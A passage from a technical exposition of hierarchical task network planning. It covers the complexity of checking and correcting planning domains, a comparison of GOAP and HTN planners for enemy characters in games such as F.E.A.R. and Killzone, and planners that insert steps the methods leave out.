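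An algorithm that could always tell whether f can appear could therefore always decide plan existence, which no algorithm can do. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Brand, Ganian and colleagues, 2024) describes this reduction for action executability, the problem of deciding whether a plan can include a specified collection of actions.

In decidable cases, the author can use an ordinary planner to check whether the methods allow a forbidden action. The author gives that action an extra effect, a fact recording that it has happened, and adds a final action that requires this fact. Any plan the planner then finds contains the forbidden action and shows that the methods allow it.

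The same approach can check whether a plan could omit a required action. In the purchasing domain, the initial state could include the fact "no approval yet", the approval action could delete it, and a final action could require it. The planner returns a split purchase with the original methods, but with the repaired methods it tries every option and reports failure, which proves that no plan for a purchase of 1,200 omits approval. This proof covers only that task and initial state, so the author has to repeat it for others. It also requires a planner that is guaranteed to finish its search, and a simple depth-first planner can get stuck in a recursive method.

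Some useful questions remain undecidable even when every task has a fixed order. For example, an author might want to confirm that an edited domain still allows exactly the same plans. Totally ordered methods can express any context-free grammar, and no procedure can decide in general whether two such grammars generate the same strings.

### Checking a single plan

Plan verification, which means checking whether the methods permit one particular plan, is easier than plan existence. In grammar terms, verification means checking whether a given string belongs to the language, while plan existence means checking whether the language contains any string. Verification is still NP-complete in general, which is why Höller and colleagues wanted each planner in the 2020 competition to return its decomposition.

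Verification is hard because tasks can be interleaved. Brand and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete even with no compound tasks, only two kinds of action, and no preconditions or effects. The tasks form several chains, each in a fixed order, and the checker must decide whether interleaving them could produce the plan. When the plan contains an action a, the checker may not know which chain it came from, and a wrong guess may not cause a problem until much later in the plan. The problem is easy if all the tasks form one chain.

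When methods are totally ordered, a program can check a plan by parsing it, much as it would parse a sentence. The standard CYK algorithm considers every unbroken stretch of the plan, starting with the shortest, and records which tasks could have produced it. For the plan with three orders of 400, it would find the following:

| Actions in the plan | Task that could produce them |
|---|---|
| 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 | Buy 400 |
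| 1–4 and 3–6 | Buy 800 |
| 1–6 | Buy 1,200 |

The last row confirms that the methods permit the plan, and the table shows how they produced it. For a fixed grammar, the time the check takes grows with the cube of the plan's length. *But It Was True When I Checked* (2026) cites an extension of CYK to methods with preconditions. The paper itself covers translating SHOP's method conditions for planning with partly unordered tasks, where a condition that holds when the planner chooses a method may no longer hold when the first subtask starts.

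Some methods have no subtasks, so applying one removes a task from the plan without replacing it. Verification also has lower complexity in domains without such methods. In the 2023 planning competition, 11 of the 24 totally ordered domains and 8 of the 11 partially ordered domains had none.

Verification can catch a faulty planner or a plan that somebody altered afterwards, but not a faulty method. A verifier accepts the three orders of 400 under the original purchasing methods because those methods allow them.

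### Correcting a faulty domain

A modeller who finds an unwanted plan has to decide which methods to change. In recent theoretical work on this problem, the modeller lists the plans that the domain should allow and the plans that it should not. The task is to find changes to the domain that satisfy both lists, or in some versions the smallest set of such changes.

All the versions studied fall between NP and a harder class called Σ₂ᵖ. The forbidden list helps explain why the harder class comes up. One decomposition is enough to show that a corrected domain allows a plan, but excluding a plan requires showing that no possible decomposition produces it. The researchers see these results as a reason to hope that efficient tools are possible, since the problems are far easier than general HTN planning.

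Correcting methods from a list of example plans may leave most of a fault in place. Suppose the office's list of forbidden plans contains only the three orders of 400. Deleting the single rule that splits 800 into 400 and 400 removes this plan and leaves the approved purchase untouched. But the program could still place four orders of 300 without approval, or avoid the manager in hundreds of other ways. The repair with the separate "fulfil" task removes all of these plans because its author worked from the spending rule itself. An automatic correction tool would therefore be most useful for identifying the methods involved in an unwanted plan, while a person decides what the general rule should be.

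### Restrictions that make checking possible

How hard a domain is to check depends mainly on whether its tasks can loop and whether their steps can interleave. Alford and colleagues worked out how hard it is to decide whether a plan exists for each combination. The results for ground domains follow, including Erol and colleagues' undecidability result.

| How tasks may loop | Fixed order | Interleaving allowed |
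|---|---|---|
| No task leads back to itself | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Only through a method's last subtask | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Anywhere | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |

PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though it may need a very long time. EXPTIME, NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE are successively larger classes. Classical planning is also PSPACE-complete, so totally ordered domains with limited loops are no harder to check in this sense than domains without methods. Variables generally make the problem exponentially harder, and plan existence for totally ordered domains with unrestricted loops becomes 2-EXPTIME-complete.

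A fixed order helps because the planner has fewer unfinished tasks to store. Suppose there is one initial task, no method has more than four subtasks, and the tasks form a hierarchy of six levels with loops only through the last subtask. Alford and colleagues show that if the subtasks have a fixed order, the list of unfinished tasks never has more than 1 + 4 × 6 = 25 entries. If steps can interleave, their bound is 4⁶ = 4,096.

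For ground domains, a program can quickly work out which row a domain belongs in by sorting the tasks into levels and checking whether any task leads back to itself, and through which subtask. The position of a loop matters when steps can interleave. The question remains decidable if every loop goes through the last subtask or if every loop goes through the first, but it can be undecidable for a domain that mixes the two.

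These are worst-case results, and a domain in the easiest category can still produce plans its author did not expect. Alford and colleagues build a chain of tasks in which each task consists of two copies of the one below it. A person could read thirty such methods in a minute, and none of them is recursive, but together they produce a plan with more than a billion actions.

Each restriction also has a drawback. Without loops, an author cannot write "inspect the next item until none are left" for a list of unknown length. Loops through the last subtask allow this, but they cannot guarantee one closing step for each opening step, as with nested brackets, when the number of opening steps is unlimited. A fixed order rules out useful overlaps, such as when a gap in the ZenoTravel methods let a second passenger board before the plane left. If the planner may insert its own actions, it is again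 decidable whether a plan exists, but the methods no longer determine every step.

For an author who wants to limit an agent's means, a sensible default is to give subtasks a fixed order, allow loops only through the last subtask, and put any required step, such as approval, above the choice of how to do the rest. The author can then allow interleaving only for tasks that need it. A program can still check the whole domain if these unordered tasks cannot loop and everything around them has a fixed order, because the unordered tasks then add only a finite number of possible sequences.

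## Video game characters: goals in F.E.A.R., written methods in Killzone and Horizon

The planning competitions no longer compare planners that have methods with planners that don't, but video games allow a rough comparison because studios have used both kinds to control enemy soldiers. F.E.A.R., a 2005 shooter from Monolith Productions, gives each enemy some goals and a set of actions, and a planner finds a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Monolith called this form of classical planning goal-oriented action planning (GOAP). Killzone 2 and Horizon Zero Dawn, from the Amsterdam studio Guerrilla, use HTN planners with methods that developers write. According to *Social Impact*, a section of an AI textbook, Killzone 2 (2009) was the first commercial game built with HTN planning.

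Enemies in games are unusual agents because the player is supposed to beat them. One rule of thumb in *A hierarchically-layered multiplayer bot system for a first-person shooter* (Verweij, 2007), a thesis on Killzone 2, is that an enemy must be predictable, so that the player can recognise its strategy and work out a response. Johan van der Beek, who wrote that part of the thesis, argues that nobody could beat an enemy that learned a new strategy for every match.

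### Why Monolith stopped writing sequences

Monolith's earlier game No One Lives Forever 2 used finite-state machines, which are sets of behaviours with hand-written rules for switching between them. Each character had about 25 goals, such as patrolling or chasing, and each goal contained its own state machine.

*Three States and a Plan* (Orkin, 2006) describes the trouble this caused. Late in development, the team decided that characters should turn on the lights when they entered a dark room, so the programmers had to revisit the state machine inside every goal. Some policemen were so unfit that they stopped for breath during a chase, so the programmers had to add a branch to the chasing code that all characters shared. The goals also shared no information, and only the work goal recorded that a character was sitting. If the player shot a character at a desk, the character finished working,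 stood up, pushed in the chair and then fell to the floor.

Orkin had already argued for planning in *Applying Goal-Oriented Action Planning to Games* (2003). Characters that find their own sequences of actions should repeat themselves less and adapt better to their surroundings, including combinations of circumstances no developer anticipated. Developers can reuse the same actions for different characters. The planner also cannot return a sequence whose steps don't fit together, such as firing a weapon before drawing it.

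Saving labour was another motive, since F.E.A.R. had many characters and only one AI programmer. Orkin adds that older techniques could have produced any single behaviour in the game, but the number of ways the behaviours could combine became unmanageable.

### How GOAP works

The state machine in F.E.A.R. has only three states. Goto moves a character to a place, Animate plays an animation, and UseSmartObject plays an animation specified in a database entry. These are enough because characters only move and play animations. Taking cover, for example, is moving to a position and then playing a crouching animation. The planner chooses the next state and its settings.

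Developers give each type of character a set of goals and a set of actions. Orkin describes a test in which a soldier, an assassin and a rat had the same two goals, to patrol and to kill the enemy. The soldier patrolled on foot and fired a gun. The assassin ran through the level cloaked, clung to a wall, and jumped down to attack with its fists. The rat had no action that could kill anyone, so it kept patrolling.

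Each action has preconditions, effects and a cost. Some also have an extra check in ordinary code, for example whether a safe escape route exists. The planner searches backwards from the goal with A*, an algorithm that games commonly use to find the shortest route across a map:

1. Take the character's most important goal and list the conditions that are not yet true.
2. Find the actions whose effects would make one of those conditions true and whose extra checks pass.
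3. For each such action, create a partial plan. Add the action's cost to the total and its own unmet preconditions to the list.
4. Continue with the partial plan that has the lowest sum of cost so far and number of unmet conditions.
5. When a plan with no unmet conditions comes up, carry out its actions in order.

Orkin, in *Agent Architecture Considerations for Real-Time Planning in Games* (2005), works through a small case. A soldier with a loaded gun wants the target dead, and two actions have that effect. Attack needs only the loaded gun, while AttackFromCover also requires the soldier to be in cover. If every action costs 1, the search scores them like this:

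| Partial plan | Cost so far | Unmet conditions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AttackFromCover | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The soldier therefore stands in the open and shoots. The developers wanted soldiers to prefer cover, so they raised the cost of Attack to 5. Going to cover and firing from there costs 2, so the soldier now does that whenever cover is available and otherwise shoots from the open.

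Characters plan again when something goes wrong. In one scene, a soldier heads for a player in an office, and the player slams the door and holds it shut. The soldier kicks the door, but it stays closed, and the game records in the soldier's memory that the door is blocked. The next plan takes the soldier around the side of the office and through a window to the player.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote

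Soldiers in F.E.A.R. seem to flank the player, although the game has no flanking behaviour. A simple squad routine orders soldiers into cover. If a wall is in the way, a soldier may take a back route and come out at the player's side. Two soldiers who advance to closer cover on either side of the player can look like a coordinated pincer attack.

GOAP probably gets too much credit for this, because the pathfinding program chose the back route and the way through the window. An HTN character with a "go to cover" action and the same pathfinding program could have ended up in the same places.

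Another surprise did depend on GOAP. Soldiers outside a grenade's blast radius turned their heads to watch it land, which the developers had not intended. Their goal was to escape danger, but the actions for running away and flinching were invalid at that distance. The planner instead used an action for looking towards a disturbance, which the developers had written for noises. This action satisfied the goal because it had the same listed effect as the other two, that the disturbance no longer exists.

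This made the soldiers look more alert, but it also shows a risk of specifying only the end result. Looking at a grenade satisfied the goal of removing the danger, just as running away did. Only the extra checks on each action stopped soldiers inside the blast radius from merely looking.

Players also misunderstood how the soldiers made decisions. The game decided what the soldiers would do and then chose their spoken lines, but one player was impressed that they gave each other orders and then followed them. The last survivor of a squad would call for reinforcements. The game had no mechanism for sending any, but players assumed that the next enemies they met were the ones the soldier had called.

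### Written branches at Guerrilla

Soldiers in the first Killzone followed fixed sequences of actions, chosen by a priority system. For Killzone 2, Guerrilla replaced the fixed sequences with an HTN planner, which it later developed further for Horizon Zero Dawn.

Guerrilla explains the planner with the task of eating fruit. Guerrilla uses "method" to mean a list of branches, each of which corresponds to one method in the formal definition of HTN planning. The planner tries the branches from top to bottom. The first might use fruit the character is carrying, the next might fetch some from home, and the last might buy some in a shop.

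The first branch's precondition is that the character has an item X, that X is edible, and that X is a fruit. The planner looks for a fact that matches each part in turn and backtracks when it can't find one. It might try a wallet, which is not edible, then a sandwich, which is edible but not a fruit, before settling on a banana. The planner then replaces the task with three others: take the banana, prepare it and eat it. Preparing is a compound task, which means peeling for a banana and unwrapping for a sandwich.

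The order of the branches sets the character's preferences, much as the cost of the Attack action does in F.E.A.R. Branch order is easier to reason about, because a designer can see which branch comes first without adding up the costs of whole plans.

Horizon's herds use the planner too. AI and Games' *Behind The AI of Horizon Zero Dawn (Part 1)* explains that each herd has a group agent, which has no body in the game and assigns roles to the machines. If the player attacks a herd, the machines that gather resources flee together while the combat machines fight. Before a machine attacks, a function scores how interesting the attack would be, based partly on how close the machine is and whether the player is aware of it. The planner uses this score as a precondition. The other machines circle the player and wait their turn, because the player would quickly die if they all attacked at once.

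Many games use behaviour trees, a simpler alternative to HTN planning. Like methods, they break high-level tasks down into actions, but the designer has to specify every behaviour explicitly and the character does not plan ahead. An HTN character works out the whole sequence before starting, so it can avoid beginning something it can't finish. Artar's thesis describes behaviour trees as highly controllable but hard to expand, and GOAP as easy to expand but hard to control, and proposes a hybrid of the two.

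### One fight under both planners

In this constructed example, a soldier has the following four actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Effect | GOAP cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to cover | Cover is within reach | In cover | 1 |
| Reload | Has ammunition | Gun loaded | 1 |
| Fire from cover | Gun loaded, in cover | Player dead | 1 |
| Fire in the open | Gun loaded | Player dead | 5 |

The GOAP soldier also gets the goal that the player is dead. The HTN soldier gets the task of killing the player, with these branches:

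1. If cover is within reach and the gun is loaded, go to cover and fire from cover.
2. If cover is within reach and the soldier has ammunition, go to cover, reload and fire from cover.
3. If the gun is loaded, fire in the open.
4. If the soldier has ammunition, reload and fire in the open.

The two soldiers behave almost identically except when the gun is empty and cover is nearby. The HTN soldier then always reloads in cover, while the GOAP soldier has two plans with a cost of 3, one of which is to reload in full view of the player before moving.

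A designer can fix this by requiring the soldier to be in cover to reload. But then a soldier with no cover nearby can't reload, so the designer has to add a separate action for reloading in the open, with a higher weight in the planner's search. Orkin reported the same difficulty in 2005. To make characters draw a weapon before approaching a target, Monolith had to give actions stricter preconditions, which made them harder to reuse. He wanted to add compound actions for cases where designers always want the same sequence, which is what methods provide.

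Another designer now adds a mounted laser that runs off a generator, an example adapted from Orkin's 2003 article. One action switches on the generator and another fires the laser. A GOAP soldier without ammunition does both in that order, although nobody wrote that sequence. The HTN soldier has no branch that applies, so the planner reports failure.

The new actions can also change what other soldiers do. If firing the laser has a cost of 1 and the power is already on, this plan has a lower cost than going to cover and shooting, which has a cost of 2. Soldiers with loaded guns and good cover would leave both and head for the laser. The designer can prevent this by raising the laser's cost to 8. In the HTN version, the designer adds a fifth branch at the bottom of the list, and soldiers who can use any of the first four behave as before.

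Methods can also cover some unforeseen cases. Guerrilla's branch for carried food isn't specific to bananas, so it would also work for a pear added later. The objects that fill a method's slots can vary, but its steps stay fixed.

To reserve the laser for the player, the designers can remove the action from the GOAP soldier's set or delete the fifth HTN branch. Forbidding a combination of permitted actions is harder in GOAP. Suppose soldiers may switch on generators and may fire lasers, but must not do both in one plan. The GOAP designer needs to add a fact recording who switched on the power, and a precondition on the laser that checks this fact. The HTN designer writes no method containing that sequence, though other methods in the domain could still combine to produce it.

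The designer may also want soldiers to turn on the lights before entering a dark room. In GOAP, the designer adds an action for the light switch and one precondition to the movement action, and the planner then includes the switch in any plan that needs it. Adding the same precondition to the HTN soldier's movement would block every plan that enters a dark room, because a standard HTN planner can't insert the missing step. The designer has to add that step to each branch that involves movement. If all movement went through a single compound task, the designer would only need to change that task's methods.

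### Measurements from shipped games

Jacopin (2014), in *Game AI Planning Analytics*, recorded the plans that characters made in three shooters. Jacopin's team played F.E.A.R., and a developer at each of the other studios supplied the logs for Killzone 3 and Transformers: Fall of Cybertron (High Moon Studios, 2012). The averages and percentages below are calculated from Jacopin's totals.

| | F.E.A.R. | Killzone 3 | Fall of Cybertron |
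|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | GOAP | HTN | HTN |
| Recorded play | 3 h 45 min | 13 min | 35.5 min |
| Plans | 6,679 | 2,349 | 8,751 |
| Different actions used | 55 | 44 | 137 |
| Average actions per plan | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Share of plans that repeat the most common fixed sequence | 35% | 5% | 21% |

Jacopin concludes that GOAP plans usually have one or two actions, while HTN plans have two to five. The gap is smaller for Killzone 3 without its most frequent action, which only records the active plan. That action occurred 2,355 times, about once per plan, and excluding it reduces the average plan length to 1.7 actions.

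The last row shows that more than a third of the plans in F.E.A.R. were the same two steps, going to a place and using an object there, even though the planner was free to find any sequence. The plans were therefore less varied than Orkin's claim that planning makes characters less repetitive would suggest. Players may not have noticed, since different objects trigger different animations.

Much of the authoring work in all three games also went into actions that characters rarely used. Characters used half of the actions in F.E.A.R. 22 times or fewer each, and the corresponding limits in the other two games were 33 and 30. In each game, a fifth of the actions accounted for at least 80% of all use.

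Jacopin also reports that planning became faster, with the median number of plans per second for each character roughly doubling from F.E.A.R. to Killzone 3 and again from Killzone 3 to Fall of Cybertron. This measures how often the games called their planners, so it doesn't show that HTN planners need less computing time. The recordings come from different levels and players, and they leave out the characters' goals, so they don't show how often a character was replanning for the same goal.

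### Measurements from controlled tests

In *HTN or State Space* (2013), Černý and Gemrot had planners compete in two small games. They used an HTN planner called JSHOP2, a Java relative of SHOP2, and two classical planners, SGPlan 6 and Metric-FF.

The first game was a puzzle in which two spies race through rooms full of traps and weapons to collect items. The researchers ran 810 matches on 45 random maps at three speeds. SGPlan beat JSHOP2 in 86% of their matches, and JSHOP2 beat Metric-FF in 87%. The differences were highly significant, but neither approach was consistently better, since the two classical planners, SGPlan and Metric-FF, came first and last. Even on the smallest maps, Metric-FF had no plan for 87% of its steps, compared with around 30% for the other two.

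The second game was a gunfight between two pairs of soldiers, played over 720 matches. The planners used either low-level actions or roles that the researchers defined for each soldier. A low-level HTN version could not find a plan within several seconds, so the researchers left it out. Against planners using low-level actions, classical planners that assigned roles won 69% to 79% of their matches, and JSHOP2 with roles won 71% to 79%. When both sides used roles, the planners did not differ significantly.

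The level at which people described the problem therefore mattered more than the type of planner. Designers of GOAP games can get some of the same benefit by writing larger actions, but larger actions are harder to reuse.

Černý and Gemrot also describe how hard each version was to write. The classical version of the puzzle was straightforward, but a simple set of methods performed far worse than either classical planner. They had to add advice on which options to try first and a separate pathfinder before JSHOP2 could compete. Both versions of the gunfight with roles took about the same effort. These reports reflect the two researchers' own experience, which they did not test with other users. The matches measured winning, so they also provide little evidence about which enemies are more enjoyable to fight.

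### How fast GOAP can run

In the worst case, the time GOAP's search takes grows exponentially with the number of actions and the length of the plan. Prévost, Cardon and colleagues, in *Topological Planning with Post-unique and Unary Actions* (2023), write that this limits a game to controlling about a dozen characters between two frames. They noticed that plans in real shooters have a simple structure, and turned it into three restrictions:

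- Each action changes only one thing.
- In any given situation, no two actions have the same effect.
- No action occurs twice in a plan.

The first two restrictions alone still allow problems whose shortest plans are exponentially long, so Prévost and colleagues also limit how actions can undo one another. Their algorithm solves the resulting problems in time proportional to the number of actions and links between them.

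A horse breeder in Red Dead Redemption 2, for example, has to fill a trough with water and a feeder with hay. The breeder picks up a bucket, fills it, fills the trough, puts the bucket down, takes a haystack and fills the feeder. The algorithm works backwards from the goal to find one chain of actions for the water and another for the hay. It adds the steps of picking up and putting down the bucket, because filling the trough requires the bucket and taking hay requires empty hands, and then puts all the actions in order.

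In a test based on characters from three commercial games, the program made more than three million plans of up to ten actions in under 1.67 milliseconds, a tenth of the time between frames at 60 frames per second. The test ran outside any game, on an eight-core desktop processor.

Much of this speed comes from letting only one action produce each effect. The planner never has to choose between shooting and using a laser, because extra checks on the actions have already ruled one out. By writing those checks, developers determine what the character will do in each situation nearly as fully as they would by writing methods. Prévost and colleagues acknowledge that GOAP developers would like to relax this restriction.

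### What developers say about control

Ubisoft Quebec moved from large state machines to GOAP for Assassin's Creed Odyssey and used it again in Immortals Fenyx Rising. Girard (2021), an AI programmer at the studio, describes the change in detail in *Postmortem*. The main gain was modularity, which let designers swap behaviours in and out without breaking other types of enemy. Girard thinks this alone would have justified the change. Designers lost the total control they were used to, but the team felt they didn't need it if the planner could handle some of the complexity.

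Planning was especially useful for large creatures whose attacks had very different ranges. Designers only had to specify each attack's range and a few other details. The planner then determined whether the creature should walk further to a better position or attack sooner from a worse one, so nobody had to write rules for every arrangement of the battlefield.

The studio was slower to realise that the best plan isn't always good for the game. A character that always chose the same sword swing looked broken or stupid to players. GOAP did not provide variety by itself, so the team first added a random amount to the action costs. For the second game, it mostly replaced this with a cost that depended on when the character had last used the action, and nearly every plan ended with a step that controlled pacing.

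In the Killzone 2 thesis, Van der Beek gives a different reason for wanting control. A soldier might do best by opening a door and firing into the room, but the game may be more fun if the player opens the door and starts the fight. Scripts can therefore give characters orders that override most of their own choices. HTN planning did not remove the need for these orders, since the planner also makes choices that the story's writers may not want.

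Both approaches need tools to show what the planner did. Ubisoft's developers logged every option the planner considered, because they spent more time asking why a character had not done something than why it had. *HTN Planning in Decima* (Verweij, 2024) includes a diagram of how Guerrilla's planner backtracks and describes how the studio's developers inspect decompositions while the game runs. A decomposition also records which task each action served, unlike a list of GOAP actions and costs.

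High Moon Studios appears to have used both GOAP and HTN planning in its Transformers series. According to Episode Calendar's listing for a video about the series, the studio adopted GOAP, and the video then introduces HTN planning as an alternative. Jacopin's data show that Fall of Cybertron used an HTN planner. Troy Humphreys, who recorded those data at High Moon, wrote an introduction to HTN planning in which a monster called the Trunk Thumper uproots trees and attacks with them.

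In Game Informer's *The Enemies & AI Of Transformers* (2011), game director Matt Tieger explains why High Moon reworked its enemies for Fall of Cybertron. Players could transform and fly half a mile away before most enemies had committed to an action, so the enemies had to react faster. Tieger also wanted players to be able to tell what enemies were about to do, because a player who outwits an enemy feels clever. The studio added visible changes of shape and distinctive sounds as cues. One type of sniper doesn't attack while flying, so players who hear it transform can leave cover and find a better firing position. Tieger doesn't mention planners, so these were reasons for the redesign but not necessarily for choosing HTN planning. The frequent planning in Jacopin's logs fits the need for quick reactions, though, and Jacopin cites a report by Humphreys that the planner was the fastest AI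 component in the game.

Studios have continued to use both approaches. Verweij said in a 2024 talk that HTN planning drives the high-level decisions of Guerrilla's characters. Dying Light (2015) also used HTN planning. Prévost and colleagues list Rise of the Tomb Raider, Middle-earth: Shadow of Mordor and the Assassin's Creed series since Odyssey as users of GOAP. These examples don't show which approach is more common across the industry.

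## Letting the planner add steps the methods leave out

The HTN soldier could not enter a dark room unless somebody had included switching on the light in the right method. Some planners avoid this problem by adding actions that no method includes, which is called task insertion. The author writes the main steps and the planner fills the gaps, much as a classical planner would. This makes the methods less work to write, but they no longer determine everything the agent may do.

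### A parcel without a plane

*Refining HTN Methods via Task Insertion with Preferences* (Xiao, Wan and colleagues, 2019) describes a parcel that has to go from a warehouse in city A to a shop in city B. Each compound task has one method. The method for shipping the parcel consists of a truck journey to the airport, a flight, and a second truck journey to the shop. Each of these breaks down into three actions, so the methods produce a single sequence of nine.

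| Step | Action | What the step needs | Parcel afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load | First truck at the warehouse | In the first truck |
| 2 | Drive to airport A | First truck at the warehouse | In the first truck |
| 3 | Unload | First truck at airport A | At airport A |
| 4 | Load | Plane at airport A | In the plane |
| 5 | Fly to airport B | Plane at airport A | In the plane |
| 6 | Unload | Plane at airport B | At airport B |
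| 7 | Load | Second truck at airport B | In the second truck |
| 8 | Drive to the shop | Second truck at airport B | In the second truck |
| 9 | Unload | Second truck at the shop | At the shop |

These nine actions are the plan if the plane is waiting at airport A. If it is at airport B instead, steps 1 to 3 still work, but step 4 fails because there is no plane to load. An ordinary HTN planner has no other method to try, so it reports failure, even though the plane could fly to A empty.

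A planner with task insertion keeps the nine actions in order and makes step 4 possible by adding a flight to airport A after step 3. The plan is now load, drive, unload, fly, load, fly, unload, load, drive, unload, and every action is possible when it is reached. The empty flight could also come before step 1, 2 or 3. The planner could also add pointless return flights, so the number of valid plans is unlimited. Xiao and colleagues therefore search first for plans with few insertions.

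The formal definition comes from Geier and Bercher (2011), in *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion*. Let D again be the set of action sequences that the methods can produce, and E the set of sequences that the agent can execute from the initial state. An ordinary HTN plan has to belong to both sets. With insertion, the definition becomes:

Plans = { w ∈ E : w contains some d ∈ D }

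Here "contains" means that deleting zero or more actions from w leaves d, with its order unchanged. The sequence d does not have to be executable by itself. In the parcel example, d is the nine-action sequence and w is the ten-action plan. Geier and Bercher point out that methods in ordinary HTN planning specify what must not be in a plan, while methods in planning with insertion specify what has to be in it.

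### From a fixed procedure to free search

Designers can choose how much a planner may add. SHOP2 and other ordinary HTN planners add nothing. At the other extreme, Geier and Bercher's definition lets the planner insert any action anywhere. If the author then supplies a goal and no tasks, the problem becomes classical planning.

Between these extremes, the author can list the actions that the planner may insert. Pantůčková and Barták (2025) built such a planner in *Parsing-based Planner for Totally Ordered HTN Planning with Task Insertion*. In their example, a truck is at location 1 and a package at location 2 has to go to location 3. The delivery method contains only two steps, loading at location 2 and unloading at location 3, and the insertion list contains only driving. The planner returns a plan to drive to location 2, load, drive to location 3 and unload. The planner chooses the route,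 but the methods still control loading and unloading.

FAPE, a planner for problems in which actions take time, has a similar setting for each action. Bit-Monnot, Ghallab and colleagues (2020) explain in *FAPE* that an action the domain's author marks as task dependent may appear only where the original problem or another action's subtasks call for it. The planner can use unmarked actions freely. If every action is marked, FAPE works as an ordinary HTN planner.

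An author can also allow any insertion but attach a cost to it, so that the planner prefers plans with few or low-cost additions. The cost affects which plan the planner returns first but doesn't rule out any plan. If the only way to finish the task requires a very high-cost action, the planner will still use it. The laser's high cost in the GOAP example worked the same way.

### Methods for part of a domain

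Hybrid planners use methods for the parts of a domain that have them and plan from single actions elsewhere. The 1998 proposal by Kambhampati and colleagues gives the example of a traveller who wants to get from Phoenix to San Francisco. Methods cover going by bus and by train, and both include buying a ticket. Hitchhiking is also available as an action, but no method includes it.

A planner that works from the actions alone could have the traveller board a bus and get out in San Francisco without paying. Kambhampati and colleagues prevent this by requiring the planner to achieve a condition through the highest-level task that achieves it. Getting out of the bus is part of a bus journey, which is part of travelling, so the planner has to start from "travel", which includes buying a ticket.

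The rule doesn't determine whether the traveller may hitchhike, because hitchhiking isn't part of any larger task. The author can decide this by marking a condition as fully covered by the methods, meaning that they already include every acceptable way of achieving it. If the author marks "being at a place" this way, the planner never considers hitchhiking. Otherwise hitchhiking is allowed, but the planner should try the methods first.

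This mark could have shown whether the two-mile limit in the first travel example was deliberate. Somebody still has to judge when the coverage is complete. Kambhampati and colleagues write that checking completeness can be quite tedious, and that work on applications of HTN planning rarely acknowledged the need for the check.

The rule about starting from the highest level can also go wrong. If someone only wants a train ticket for their collection, a planner following the rule would plan a whole train journey, because buying a ticket is part of one. Method writers therefore list the primary effects of each compound task, and the planner uses the task only to achieve those effects.

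In another approach, the hierarchical goal network, methods work on goals instead of tasks, replacing each goal with a series of smaller ones. Shivashankar, Kuter and colleagues introduced it in *A Hierarchical Goal-Based Formalism and Algorithm for Single-Agent Planning* (2012), partly to reduce the human effort that detailed domain models require. To deliver the parcel, a method could set the goals of having it at airport A, then at airport B, then at the shop. Each goal is a fact about the world, so the planner can look for any actions that make it true, including flying the plane in empty to collect the parcel.

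Goals also make some faulty methods easier to catch. If the last subgoal of the faulty taxi method were that the traveller is at the park, a plan in which the traveller pays the driver and stays at home would not satisfy it. But goals are a poor way to require an action if no existing fact records that it happened. To make sure that the traveller pays the driver, the author would have to add a fact such as "fare paid" and make it a subgoal.

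*The GoDeL Planning System* (Shivashankar, Alford and colleagues, 2013) develops the idea into a planner for incomplete sets of methods. The paper reports that, on three standard domains, GoDeL worked correctly with partial knowledge, improved as it was given more, and matched a leading hierarchical planner when given full knowledge. Someone writing methods can therefore start with a few and add others where the planner is slow or its plans are poor.

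### Why insertion makes the question decidable

When tasks can loop and their steps can interleave, no algorithm can always determine whether an ordinary HTN problem has a plan. Letting the planner insert steps freely makes the question decidable, even though it allows more plans.

HTN planning becomes decidable when the planner can insert actions, because loops in the decomposition tree become unnecessary. If a task X leads, several levels down the tree, to another copy of X, the lower copy can replace the upper one, and everything between them can be removed. Some actions disappear from the tree, but the planner can insert the same actions at the same points, so the final plan doesn't change. Repeating this removes every loop. The undecidability proof for ordinary HTN planning also no longer applies, because it depends on two grammars having to match letter by letter, and with insertion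 the planner can add any missing letter.

Geier and Bercher turn this into a limit on plan length. Let |C| be the number of compound tasks, b the largest number of subtasks in any method, and |V| the number of facts. Without loops, the tree is at most |C| levels deep, so it produces at most b^|C| actions. Between two of these actions, the planner never needs to pass through the same state twice, so it needs at most 2^|V| insertions there. If a plan exists at all, there is one with at most this many actions:

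b^|C| × (2^|V| + 1)

The parcel domain has three compound tasks (shipping, truck journey and flight) and at most three subtasks per method. Thirteen facts are enough to describe where the parcel, the plane and the two trucks can be. The limit on plan length is therefore 3³ × (2¹³ + 1) = 221,211 actions, far more than the ten the parcel needs. A program could in principle check every sequence up to that length and then stop.

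Alford, Bercher and Aha worked out exactly how hard the question is in *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning with Task Insertion* (2015). The table compares their results with those for ordinary HTN planning with unrestricted recursion.

| Domain | No insertion | Free insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, fixed order | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Ground, interleaving allowed | Undecidable | NEXPTIME-complete |
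| With variables, fixed order | 2-EXPTIME-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| With variables, interleaving allowed | Undecidable | 2-NEXPTIME-complete |

When tasks have a fixed order and the problem has no variables, planning with insertion is as hard as classical planning. Letting tasks interleave makes it harder because the planner may have to break down most of the tasks before it can settle their order.

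These gains depend on the planner being free to insert any action. The argument about loops works only if the planner can put back any action that the cut removed, and it can't if the action is not on the list of those it may insert. Planning with an empty list is ordinary HTN planning, so planning with lists is also undecidable in general. Restricting insertion gives the method author more control but loses the guarantee that a search can always end with an answer.

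Pantůčková and Barták's planner shows how the search works in practice:

1. Use the methods to produce a sequence of actions, ignoring preconditions and starting with the shortest sequences.
2. Give each action in the sequence a new precondition that only the previous action can make true.
3. Ask a classical planner to reach the end of the sequence, using these actions and the listed ones.
4. If it fails, return to step 1 for the next sequence.

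The extra preconditions force the classical planner to carry out the whole procedure in order. If no plan exists, the program may run forever. Pantůčková and Barták built a second version, which calls the classical planner each time it reaches an unmet precondition instead of filling all the gaps at once.

They had no standard problems that required the planner to insert steps, so they made two sets and allowed five minutes per problem. The first set used a delivery domain from the 2020 competition, with route-finding removed from the methods. Its 36 problems had shortest plans of 8 to 564 actions. Both versions returned plans of the same length, but the one that filled all the gaps at once was faster.

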